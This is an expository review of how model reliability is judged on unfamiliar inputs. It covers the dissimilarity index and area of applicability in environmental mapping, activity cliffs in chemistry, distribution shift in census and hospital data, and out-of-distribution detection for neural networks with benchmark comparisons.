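How well a model predicts unfamiliar molecules depends on how one defines "unfamiliar". Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, tested 14 models on eight datasets with ten ways of separating test molecules from training molecules. A common method holds out whole scaffolds, so that no test molecule has the same core of rings and connecting links as a training molecule. This was not much harder for the models than a random split. The hardest method grouped molecules by overall chemical similarity and held out whole groups.

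A plausible explanation is that molecules with different scaffolds can still share most of their smaller fragments, so a new scaffold can be close to the training data in the features the model uses. The test set in a scaffold split then resembles a spatial block that is far from the training data on the map but has the same climate.

Fooladi and colleagues also compared each model's performance on familiar molecules with its performance on unfamiliar ones. The correlation was about 0.9 for scaffold splits but only about 0.4 for splits by similarity. The model that performs best on familiar molecules is therefore a reasonable choice for molecules with new scaffolds, but may well not be the best for molecules that differ more from the training data.

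### Published maps with the area drawn

A map-maker usually doesn't know how large the model's errors are far from the training data, so they can only calculate the area of applicability and see how much of the map it covers.

Ludwig, Moreno Martínez and colleagues (2022), in *Global maps from local data*, reworked the models behind three global maps and compared their prediction performance and area of applicability with those of the originals. In a further study of published global maps, including those of soil nematodes and leaf traits, Ludwig, Moreno-Martinez and colleagues (2023) kept only the predictors relevant for spatial prediction. The simpler models transferred better to new places, produced more accurate maps, and performed no worse in densely sampled areas. Reliable global maps without gaps were still not possible because too many parts of the world lacked reference data.

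The gain in accuracy matters because a larger area of applicability alone would be weak evidence of a better model. Each predictor is another way for a cell to differ from the training data, so removing one can bring a cell inside the area just because the distance no longer includes that difference.

More training data can also extend the area, but the gain may be small. *Crowdsourced biodiversity monitoring fills gaps in global plant trait mapping* (Lusk, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) presents global maps of 31 plant traits, such as leaf area and wood density. The training data from expert vegetation surveys covered 430,213 grid cells. Adding plant records from a database that includes many volunteer observations raised the total about sixfold, to 2,646,876 cells. The area of applicability grew by an average of 2.43 percentage points across all traits and map resolutions. The largest gain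 was 9.22 points, for wood fibre length on the most detailed map.

One likely reason for the small average gain is that both kinds of data cluster in the same places, particularly Europe, North America, Japan and Australia, and another record from an environment the data already cover does not expand the area of applicability.

The extra records did not improve accuracy overall. The models trained only on surveys did marginally better on average in tests against surveys left out of training. Surveys are too scarce in the newly added parts of the area for those tests to show whether the predictions there are good.

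Lusk and colleagues also had to deal with missing predictor values, which boosted trees, their type of model, can handle but the DI, as a distance, cannot. Dropping every incomplete cell would have discarded much of the training data and probably made the area of applicability too small, while dropping every incomplete predictor would probably have made it too large. They filled in the missing values instead, so their area depends partly on how well they did that. They published predictions for all cells that had enough data, with the area of applicability as a separate layer, much as Hengl and colleagues had recommended.

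When a study only needs an average, the excluded cases can go unnoticed. Emde, Sakhaee and colleagues (2025), in *Site‐Specific Drivers of Land‐Use Change Effects on Organic Carbon in German Agriculture*, estimated how much carbon German soils would gain or lose if, for example, cropland became grassland. They trained a model on grassland sites and used it to predict how much carbon cropland sites would hold as grassland. Before predicting, they removed every cropland site outside the model's area of applicability, using a threshold of 0.95, apparently the quantile rule from the 2020 preprint.

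The remaining sites gained an average of 44.6 tonnes of carbon per hectare down to a depth of 90 cm. Emde and colleagues call their averages national, but they cover only the sites that passed the check. If the removed cropland has unusual soils that would gain much more or much less carbon, the true national average is different. Removing those sites was sensible because their predictions had no relevant test, but readers need to know which land the average covers.

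Meyer and Pebesma claim only that the cross-validation error should hold on average inside the area of applicability, and this error may be large. Some authors also claim more than this definition supports. *Mapping desert shrub aboveground biomass in the Junggar Basin, Xinjiang, China* (2025) describes the inside of the area as the regions "where model predictions are reliable".

*Variation in wood density across South American tropical forests* (2025) combines several checks. One marks places where a predictor lies outside its training range. Another refits the models on 1,000 random halves of the data and marks conditions under which the predictions vary too much, which can identify places with some training data but too little for stable predictions.

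### Single predictions and groups

The weak correlation for ports counts less against the DI than it seems to, because even a perfect measure of familiarity could not reliably indicate the error of a single prediction. Suppose half of the inputs are familiar to a model and half are not, and the DI separates the two halves perfectly. The errors in each half follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation twice as large for the unfamiliar half. Some unfamiliar inputs will still have accurate predictions by chance, and some familiar ones will have bad predictions.

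In this example, the correlation between unfamiliarity and error size is only about 0.39. An input picked at random from the unfamiliar half has a larger error than one from the familiar half about 70 times in 100. If we pick 25 from each half, the unfamiliar group has the larger average error more than 99 times in 100.

The result for ports is essentially a test of single predictions. Each port's error is an average over many months, but averaging helps little when the model misjudges a port in the same direction month after month. In *Watching Trade from Space*, the part of the error that stays constant at each port has a standard deviation of 1.83 log units, compared with 0.80 for the part that changes over time. Typical error could therefore differ substantially between familiar and unfamiliar ports even with a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.3, but 68 ports are too few to measure the difference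 well.

Averages over groups give stronger results. For example, the correlation was 0.71 for countries in the Flickr photographs, and Schultz and colleagues could separate groups of materials perfectly in 16 of 20 cases. But grouping doesn't guarantee a strong link, as the correlation for photographs of common objects was only 0.34 even though each accuracy was an average over many images.

Users can therefore expect larger errors on average in the cells with the highest DIs, and have good reason to send field teams there first. The size of the difference varies so much between studies that users need to estimate it from their own data. A high DI in a single cell is a reason to check the prediction, but weak evidence that the prediction is wrong.

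## False alarms and missed errors

Prediction errors can grow with distance from the training data because the true outcome can change more over a longer distance. A short inequality makes this precise and helps explain when the dissimilarity index (DI) flags an accurate prediction and when it stays low for an inaccurate one.

### Why distance limits the error

Let f(x) be the true outcome at a new input x, g(x) the model's prediction, and t the nearest training point. Then

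|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ |g(t) − f(t)| + |g(x) − g(t)| + |f(x) − f(t)|

The error at the new input x is at most the error at the training point t, plus the change in the prediction between the two points, plus the change in the true outcome between them. The modeller can calculate the change in the prediction and, if the measurement at t was accurate, the error at t. The change in the true outcome is unknown, but if the true outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance, this change is at most L × d(x, t), where d(x, t) is the distance between x and t.

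Suppose the nearest plot has 100 species, and the model predicts 104 there and 110 at the new site. If the distance between them is 0.5 and the number of species changes by at most 20 per unit of distance, the error at the new site is at most 4 + 6 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 species. At a distance of 2, with the same predictions, the limit rises to 50.

Research on automatic control uses bounds like this. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that the true function and the model have the same L, which gives an error bound that rises steadily with distance. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) uses a similar bound to define a "trusted domain" around the training data, and plans movements that stay inside it.

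Nobody knows L for a real outcome. If two plots at a distance of 0.5 differ by 15 species, L must be at least 30, but the outcome may change faster somewhere that nobody has sampled. Meyer and Pebesma's method avoids estimating L by using the cross-validation errors that occurred at similar distances. This works if the outcome changes about as quickly around the new inputs as it does around the training points.

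*Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) combines the changes in the prediction and the truth into one term. If e(x) = f(x) − g(x) is the model's error, and this error changes by at most Lₑ per unit of distance, then

|e(x)| ≤ |e(t)| + Lₑ d(x, t)

Lₑ can be small even if L is large, because a good model changes along with the truth.

### False alarms

A false alarm is an accurate prediction with a high DI. It can happen when the outcome stops changing with a predictor. Suppose the number of species rises with rainfall up to 2,000 mm a year and then levels off, and the wettest training plot receives 2,500 mm. A random forest predicts a constant number of species above 2,500 mm, which happens to be right. Meyer and Pebesma drew a similar example with one predictor, in which the DI keeps rising beyond the last training point but the error does not.

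A model can also predict well beyond its training data because its form matches the true relationship. Suppose the number of species rises by 20 for each unit increase in a predictor, and a linear regression has estimated a rise of 19. Beyond the training data, the regression's error grows by only 1 species per unit, compared with 20 for a random forest. If the two models have the same importance scores, a site has the same DI for both.

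*Into the danger zone* (2026) gives a more general result for very smooth functions. With more training data, the error outside the training distribution also falls, though more slowly than the error inside it. The distance over which this holds depends on how smooth the function is. An engineer modelling a known physical law may be able to rely on this result, but an ecologist has little reason to assume that species counts are this smooth.

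*A novel applicability domain technique for mapping predictive reliability* (2016) compared each test compound with the training compounds on the same branch of a decision tree. If a branch accepts any molecular weight up to 100, but its training compounds weigh between 70 and 100, a compound weighing 50 is outside the range. The model correctly classified 72.6% of the 62 compounds outside the range and 67.7% of those inside. With so few compounds outside the range, the five-point difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that predictions were much worse there.

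### Activity cliffs

A missed error is a bad prediction with a low DI. *Estimation of the applicability domain of kernel-based machine learning models* divides wrong predictions about molecules into two rough classes. In the first, the molecule is too different from the training set. In the second, it resembles the training set but does not have the properties that this similarity would suggest. A distance can only identify molecules in the first class.

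An activity cliff is a pair of very similar molecules with very different potency. *Exploring QSAR models for activity-cliff prediction* describes one among inhibitors of factor Xa, a protein involved in blood clotting. Adding one hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom) to a molecule increases its inhibition almost a thousandfold. Such a small addition can change the molecule's shape or how it binds to the protein. In the inequality, L is so large that even a short distance allows an enormous error.

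Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, looked for pairs of compounds that were at least 90% similar on one of three measures but differed at least tenfold in potency. In datasets for 30 drug targets, the share of compounds belonging to such a pair ranged from 7% to 52%. They tested 24 prediction methods on these datasets, using training data that included molecules similar to the test compounds.

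All the methods performed poorly on the cliff compounds. In the worst case, the RMSE for these compounds was 0.54 log units higher than for the whole test set, which is a factor of about 3.5 in potency. For the method that did best on average, the mean gap was only 0.094 log units, a factor of about 1.2. Cliffs are a serious problem for some targets and a minor one for many others. The gap between cliff compounds and ordinary compounds is somewhat larger than these figures, because the whole test set includes the cliff compounds.

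Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Molecular Similarity Works*, sorted test molecules by how sharply their properties differed from those of similar training molecules. For lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water), the average error in the hardest quarter was 1.37 to 1.79 times that in the easiest quarter, depending on the model. The rank correlation between a molecule's error and its similarity to the nearest training molecule was between −0.01 and −0.11, so similarity to the training data barely predicted accuracy. The correlation was weak partly because Hu and colleagues built the test set from molecules that had similar neighbours in the training data.

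Their evidence for other properties is weaker. In QM9, the largest dataset, the pairs they treat as cliffs have an average similarity of 0.04 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the molecules in each pair are hardly similar.

A modeller can't calculate how sharp a cliff is for a new molecule without knowing the molecule's true property, but can check whether its closest training neighbours have similar values. If three neighbours have potencies of 1, 2 and 1,000, a prediction based on them deserves little trust, even if the new molecule is very close to all three. Neither the DI nor the local point density accounts for this variation.

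Comparing test error rates between groups of compounds inside the applicability domain can also reveal some of the errors it misses. *Rethinking the applicability domain analysis in QSAR models* (2024) examined five published models of how compounds act on the androgen receptor or pass through membranes, using decision trees to find groups of compounds with different error rates. Predictions that the applicability domain had wrongly marked as reliable fell overwhelmingly in the groups with the highest error rates. This is partly expected, because those groups contain more errors to miss.

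### Missing predictors and changed relationships

In the example of the grazed and ungrazed valleys, the distance is zero but the numbers of species differ, so no value of L makes the inequality hold.

However, a missing predictor doesn't always invalidate the error estimated by cross-validation. Suppose ungrazed sites with a certain climate have 100 species and grazed ones have 60. If 10% of the training sites are grazed, a model without grazing data predicts the average, 96, for all of them. It is wrong by 4 species at ungrazed sites and 36 at grazed ones, which gives an RMSE of 12. Cross-validation would find about the same error, and that estimate would hold wherever 10% of sites are grazed.

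In a region where 80% of the sites are grazed, the model makes the same predictions and the DI is still 0, but the RMSE is 32. Grazing and climate have the same effects on plants here, but sites with this climate average 68 species instead of 96. The relationship between climate and species differs only because the model leaves out grazing.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) examines unrecorded variables that influence both the predictors and the outcome. A shift in such a variable can both cause covariate shift and change the relationship between predictors and outcome. In the paper's simulation, the outcome rises with a predictor within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. Adding a predictor related to the unrecorded variable improved predictions for new environments. In the grazing example, cattle numbers for each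 district could be such a predictor. They would also separate the two valleys in predictor space, so the DI could reflect the difference.

Changes in the relationship between predictors and outcome appear to be common in data about people. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained models on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another. One task was to predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

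They divided each loss of accuracy between covariate shift and a changed relationship between inputs and outcome by comparing performance on the kinds of people found in both places. A kind of person with frequency p in one place and q in the other gets a weight proportional to pq / (p + q). This weight is zero for any kind found in only one place, so unfamiliar inputs cannot explain a difference that remains.

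| Training data | New data | Task | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Share from changed relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Puerto Rico | income | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mississippi | Hawaii | moving house | 8.3 | 82% |
| New York City | Bogotá | taxi trips | 16.1 | 100% |
| Nebraska | Louisiana | public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% |
| 2010 | 2017 | public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% |

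Accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs of training and new data. In 87.2% of these pairs, the changed relationship accounted for more than half of the loss (the paper's introduction gives 80%). *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, revised in 2025), an expanded version of the study, again found that changed relationships were the most common kind of shift, in 172 pairs from eight datasets.

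These shares probably do not apply to environmental maps. People of every age and level of education live in every US state, so a census model rarely receives unfamiliar inputs, whereas a map of a continent can include entire climates with no training data. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing predictors cause most of the changed relationships they found. They expect this problem to be rarer for images, because a picture usually contains most of the information needed to identify the object in it. For maps of species or soils, the problem is probably more common than for images but less common than for census data, though the study did not test any such maps.

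*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) expresses the division as a formula:

E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Here ℓ is the loss, such as the squared error, and E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new settings. Z₀ and Z₁ are the expected losses for a given input under the old and new relationships. The part in brackets is the effect of covariate shift, and the rest is the effect of the changed relationship. In the grazing example, all sites have the same climate, so the bracketed part is 0 and the whole increase in mean squared error, from 144 to 1,040, comes from the changed relationship. Measuring the effect of a changed relationship requires outcomes from the new setting.

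### Noisy measurements

The inequality uses the model's true error at the nearest training point, but the modeller knows only the measured outcome there, which may be wrong. If botanists found only 70 of the 100 species at a plot, a model that predicts 70 appears to have no error there and may be wrong by 30 at similar sites nearby. The risk is greatest when the plot has few other training points near it.

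Random mistakes in the measurements raise the cross-validation error, so the modeller gets some warning. But if botanists overlook 30% of the species everywhere, the training and held-out counts are both too low, so cross-validation does not reveal the problem.

Noise can also create apparent activity cliffs. Van Tilborg and colleagues removed compounds whose repeated measurements had a standard deviation of more than one log unit, an average of 4.33% per target. Smaller errors can still make two similar molecules appear to differ tenfold in potency, and they acknowledge that public data may contain noise they could not detect.

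### The weighting trap

Weighting predictors by importance can hide an unfamiliar input. If a predictor's values are nearly all the same in the training data, shuffling them hardly raises the error, so its permutation importance is close to zero even if it strongly affects the outcome elsewhere.

In an invented example, a random forest predicts the number of species from temperature and rainfall. The training temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 °C, and a rise of one standard deviation adds 20 species. Training rainfall has a standard deviation of only 50 mm, and a rise of one standard deviation adds 3 species. The two predictors are independent, their effects are linear, and the forest has learned these effects within the range of its training data. Shuffling a predictor's values then raises the mean squared error by about 2b², where b is the change in species per standard deviation.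 This increase is the predictor's importance, which is about 2 × 20² = 800 for temperature and 2 × 3² = 18 for rainfall.

Site V is 5 °C warmer than its nearest training plot, and site W is 500 mm wetter than its nearest training plot. Each site otherwise matches that plot. The average distance between training plots is 900, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Site | Difference from nearest plot | True change in species | Weighted distance | DI |
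|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 standard deviation of temperature | 20 | 1 × 800 = 800 | 0.89, outside |
| W | 10 standard deviations of rainfall | 30 | 10 × 18 = 180 | 0.20, inside |

W differs more from its plot in number of species but has the lower DI. The random forest cannot extrapolate the increase in species beyond the wettest training plot, so it may underestimate the number of species at W by almost 30.

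Multiplying by the square root of the importance would give distances of about 28 for V and 42 for W, which have the same ratio as the changes of 20 and 30 species. The milder weighting therefore works better in this idealised case. But with so little variation in rainfall, a real random forest might not learn its effect. Rainfall's importance would then be 0, and so would the square root. If rainfall were the same at every plot, the modeller would have to leave it out, which would make it a missing predictor.

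A simple safeguard is to check whether each predictor is within its training range, whatever its importance. The MESS map does this, and would give W a negative value if W's rainfall were above the training maximum. Treating all predictors alike causes false alarms over irrelevant ones, but it can catch this kind of missed error. Having experts set the weights could also help, if they know that rainfall matters outside the sampled region.

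### Distance in many dimensions

*The Curse Revisited* (2021) discusses a well-known 1999 argument by Beyer and colleagues that nearest-neighbour search may become meaningless in many dimensions, because the nearest and farthest points are nearly the same distance away.

A squared distance is a sum with one term for each predictor. If p standardised predictors are independent and normally distributed, the squared distance between two random points averages 2p, with a standard deviation of √(8p). The average grows faster than the standard deviation, so distances typically vary by about 1/√(2p) of their average, or roughly 50% for two predictors and 5% for 200.

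Suppose a new input lies five standard deviations from the training mean on a single predictor. Its typical distance from the training points is about 2.6 times that of an ordinary input when there are two predictors, but only 3% greater when there are 200, which is within the normal variation. The DI could then easily fail to flag this input, even if that one predictor determined the outcome.

Weighting helps if a few predictors are much more important than the rest. Under the same assumptions, the distances vary about as much as they would with

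p* = (Σwⱼ²)² / Σwⱼ⁴

equally weighted predictors. If 10 of the 200 predictors have a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1, p* is about 14. If all 200 weights are similar, p* stays close to 200 and weighting hardly helps.

Correlation between predictors also reduces the problem, because distances become alike more slowly when dimensions depend on one another (*On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search*, 2012). Many real datasets with hundreds of columns vary mainly in a few directions (*Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel*, 2021). Even when distances are nearly equal, the nearest neighbour can be the right one. In an example in *The Curse Revisited*, noise very rarely changes which point is nearest, because the real differences between points grow fast enough as dimensions are added.

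### Separating the two kinds of shift in medicine

A medical model can do worse at a new hospital because the patients are different or because similar patients have different outcomes there. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose a way to tell these causes apart using outcomes from the new hospital. They tested it on models that predict death within 30 days of a catheter-based heart valve replacement, using data from 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals. They trained a model on four hospitals and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each hospital in turn.

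The study used an autoencoder to measure familiarity. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the data from them. The reconstruction error is usually larger for a patient unlike those in the autoencoder's training data. The study then gave more weight to patients at the new hospital who resembled those at the training hospitals, and compared the weighted error with the error on held-out patients from the training hospitals.

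Suppose 20% of patients at the training hospitals are over 85, compared with 40% at the new one. To match the training hospitals' age mix, each older patient at the new hospital gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 and each younger one 0.8 / 0.6 ≈ 1.33. If the average squared error is 0.06 for older patients and 0.02 for younger ones, the new hospital's error is 0.036 before weighting and 0.028 after. If the error at the training hospitals is also 0.028, the difference in age explains the whole gap. A gap that remains after weighting may indicate that the relationship between the predictors and the outcome has changed, though a flaw in the model or imperfect matching could also cause it. Map-makers could make the same comparison with new field plots.

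The gap shrank or disappeared for Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, so differences between patients explained most of it. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also divided each hospital's patients into a similar and a dissimilar group, and errors were markedly larger in the dissimilar group at all five hospitals. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). This score usually rises when deaths are more common, so a higher death rate among dissimilar patients could account for part of the difference. But the model also ranked patients by risk less accurately in the dissimilar group, which a higher death rate alone would not explain.

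A clear gap remained at Hospital 5 after weighting. Its weighted death rate was 2.8%, compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that patients with the same recorded characteristics may have had different risks there. But the lower death rate alone does not explain the larger errors well, because rarer deaths usually lower the Brier score. Chance may also have contributed, since only about 45 of the hospital's 1,672 patients died.

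## Neural networks and out-of-distribution detection

The dissimilarity index (DI) suits predictors that are meaningful individually, such as temperature and rainfall. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, none of which alone indicates whether the picture shows a cat. Neural networks are the usual models for such inputs. A separate field, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, studies how to tell whether an input to a neural network came from a distribution other than the training distribution.

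### Distance between pixels

Suppose an image is a row of four pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. A striped pattern is (0, 1, 0, 1). Moving the stripes by one pixel gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which looks much the same to a person, but its Euclidean distance from the original is √4 = 2, the largest possible. A plain grey row, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), has no stripes but is only 1 away from the striped pattern.

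An undated post by the drug-design company Variational AI, *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*, compares photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, by pixel distance. Images of the same class were no closer to each other than images of different classes, and the photograph nearest to a Persian cat could be an electric fan with a similar pattern of light and dark. The neural network ResNeXt still picks the correct class for 80.9% of the images, and the probability it gave to the correct class was unrelated to the pixel distance from the nearest training image.

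As with activity cliffs, a short distance doesn't limit the error, because the true class can change completely between two images with similar pixels.

Variational AI concludes in a post that applicability domains hold chemistry back. Chemists often treat a molecule as inside the domain only if its Tanimoto distance to the nearest training molecule (roughly the share of fragments found in only one of the two) is below 0.4 or 0.6. Most drug-like molecules are further than 0.6 from any compound tested against the common targets in the post. But in the company's tests on molecules, error rose with distance for every model and every distance measure. The company's hope that better algorithms will widen the domain is reasonable, but it sells such an algorithm and the post offers no evidence that they will.

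Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) show in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that in datasets with more than 100 dimensions, a new input almost never lies inside the convex hull of the training data. As a rough illustration, a new value of one predictor has a 999/1001 (99.8%) probability of lying between the smallest and largest of 1,000 training values. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If these were independent, a new image would be within the training range on all of them only about 0.2% of the time. The convex hull is smaller than the box formed by these ranges, so a new image would lie inside the hull even less often.

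Image classifiers therefore work well on inputs that the convex hull of their training data would exclude, though how far outside the hull those inputs lie still matters. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, lie outside the training hull, but only by about 27% of its diameter. These results are good reasons to stop using hulls and pixel distances for images, but they don't show that an image classifier works on every image, or that no other distance could predict where it fails.

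### Distance in the learned representation

A neural network transforms its input in a series of layers. The final layer usually does a simple calculation on the list of numbers it receives, and that list is the learned representation. Two photographs of cats may have very different pixels but similar representations, because the network is trained to give both the same label.

Measuring distance between representations also serves the same purpose as the weights in the DI, because a change in the input that has no effect on the representation adds nothing to the distance. The review *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020) states that distances between inputs are not applicable to models that learn their own representation, and describes distance in the representation as the alternative.

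Janet, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery*, tested this on transition metal complexes, in which molecules or ions surround a metal atom. They trained a network with three hidden layers and 155 input features on 1,901 computed energies, then applied it to 116 complexes from a database of real compounds, chosen to differ from the training data. The average error was 1.5 kcal/mol on the training data and 8.6 kcal/mol on the new complexes.

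They then kept only the complexes closest to the training data. When they measured distance between input features, they could keep 64 of the 116 with an average error below 6 kcal/mol, but no cut-off brought the error below 5. When they measured distance in the learned representation, they could keep 76 with an error below 6, and a stricter cut-off reduced the error to 3 for about 30 complexes.

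The distance still missed some large errors. For one manganese complex, the network was wrong by 32 kcal/mol, although the distance and two other uncertainty measures suggested a fairly safe prediction. This can happen if the network has discarded a feature that matters for the new input, which has the same effect as a missing predictor.

A trained network offers several representations in which to measure distance, and the choice can matter a great deal. *Improved Uncertainty Estimation of Graph Neural Network Potentials* (2024) examined networks that predict energies for catalyst research. Distance in the representation did better than an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. This required a representation that stays the same when the molecule rotates, since rotation doesn't change the energy. For one network, distances taken from a different,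 less accurate network indicated the prediction error better than the network's own distances did. *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Temperature-Induced Solid-Solid Phase Transitions in Inorganic Materials* (2025) noted that the field still lacked standard ways of measuring such distances.

### Scoring an OOD detector

An OOD detector scores each input and flags it if the score is on the wrong side of a cut-off. To evaluate a detector, researchers usually mix test inputs from the training dataset with inputs from another dataset and check how well the score separates the two.

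The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false ones. It equals the probability that a random familiar input has a higher familiarity score than a random outside input. Suppose three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two outside images score 0.7 and 0.3. The familiar image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

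Another measure, FPR95, is the percentage of outside inputs that pass when the cut-off is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. It is in effect a miss rate. A perfect detector has an FPR95 of 0%, and a score unrelated to where the input came from has one of 95%.

### The softmax baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a very simple score. A classifier's final layer produces a number zₖ for each class k, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

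pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

where K is the number of classes. The score is the largest of the probabilities. If the numbers for cat, dog and truck are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the score is 0.67.

The network's probabilities always add up to 100% over the known classes, so it cannot assign any probability to "none of these". When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because it was usually even higher for real digits.

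They treated detecting wrong predictions on ordinary test data and detecting images from other sources as separate problems. For CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 93% on the first and 95% on the second, where the outside images were photographs of scenes. The score did much worse when the outside data were similar to the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was only 61% for detecting words from blogs.

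### Deep nearest neighbours

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) use a distance much like the DI in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They pass every training image through the network once and store its representation. They divide each representation by its length, so that (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). They process a new image in the same way, and its score is the straight-line distance to the k-th nearest stored point. They set the cut-off so that about 95% of familiar images score at or below it.

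Dividing by the length is essential because familiar images tend to have longer representations than outside ones, so the raw distances between familiar images can be large. Without this step, the miss rate on ImageNet was about 61 percentage points higher.

The best k depends on how many images the method stores. Sun and colleagues used k = 1,000 for the full ImageNet training set. They got nearly the same result in less time with a random 1% of the images and k = 10.

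The table shows their average miss rates over several outside datasets. Mahalanobis distance here measures how far the representation is from the mean of the nearest class. Contrastive training pulls the network's representations of the same class together.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 58% | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 38% | 87% |
| Deep nearest neighbours | 29% | 55% |
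| Deep nearest neighbours, contrastive training | 11% | 38% |

On ImageNet with ordinary training, the advantage was small. Two other scores calculated from the network's outputs had miss rates of 56% and 58%, and both had a slightly higher AUROC than nearest neighbours. The result also depended heavily on the outside data. Nearest neighbours missed 11% of close-up textures but 78% of photographs of places.

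Like the area of applicability, this method uses distances to training points and sets its cut-off without outside data. But it chooses the cut-off to accept a fixed share of familiar inputs, so the cut-off is not tied to an error estimate, as Meyer and Pebesma's threshold is.

### Benchmarks in 2025

Softmax-type scores still missed most outside images in 2025. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested four such scores on 14 networks trained on ImageNet and found an average miss rate of over 60%. The outside datasets differ from those used in 2022, so the figures are not directly comparable.

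To examine how much of the failure lies in the representation itself, they also trained a linear classifier to separate the representations of familiar inputs from those of outside inputs, using labelled examples of both. Such examples are never available for training a real detector, so the classifier's performance is a rough upper limit on what a detector could achieve. Even for a very large network with internet-scale training data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on the hardest dataset.

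Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant directions in the representation. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one outside dataset made detection worse for others, so choosing them requires knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. The DI avoids this problem because its weights depend on which predictors matter for the prediction, which the modeller can estimate from the training data.

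Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained to predict whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy was 96% on familiar data. The miss rates on two outside datasets were above 95% (SNLI) and 92% (QNLI), about the same as with a random score.

The two results have different implications for a user concerned about errors. SNLI uses the same task and the same three answers, so BART's answers may well be correct for many of the pairs it failed to flag. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, which BART's three answers do not fit. BART is small and old by current standards, so the test is weak evidence about today's large language models.

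### Detecting errors or detecting novelty

OOD detection identifies inputs that come from outside the training distribution, whereas the area of applicability is where the model's tested error still holds. A detector can identify every outside input without helping to find where that error holds. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 8 of 80 familiar images and 2 of 20 outside images. A detector that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 100%, but rejecting all the outside images leaves the error rate at 10%.

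Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that researchers should judge detectors by the errors they prevent. Most research on OOD detection is meant to prevent wrong predictions, but it tests only whether the detector can tell datasets apart. That test rewards a detector for accepting an image like those in the training data even if the classifier gets it wrong. The test also depends on which inputs count as OOD, and researchers can reasonably disagree about that, for example when a classifier trained to tell apes from bears is shown an ape of an unfamiliar species.

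They recommend a measure that averages the error rate among accepted predictions over every possible confidence cut-off. Suppose four predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Accepting one, two, three or all four of them gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average about 15%. If the wrong prediction had been the least confident, the average would be about 6%. Lower values are better, and a classifier can achieve them by preventing errors as well as by detecting them.

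Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several fields under many kinds of change. No method they took from the literature beat the softmax baseline across the whole range of changes. These are some of their results for vision transformers, one type of network, where lower values are better.

| New images | Softmax baseline | Mahalanobis distance in the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution (CIFAR-100) | 1.4% | 2.1% |
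| Distorted images (CIFAR-100) | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unfamiliar subtypes of known classes (BREEDS) | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| Classes left out of training (SVHN) | 14.7% | 12.4% |
| Images from another dataset (CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet) | 25.5% | 22.2% |

Distance did better only in the last two rows, where the images belonged to new classes. OOD benchmarks usually contain such images, which helps explain why distance methods score so well on them. Rounding had also put the baseline at a disadvantage. At the usual precision, computers round many very high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, so the score cannot rank those predictions. With higher precision, the AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 rose from 86% to 95%.

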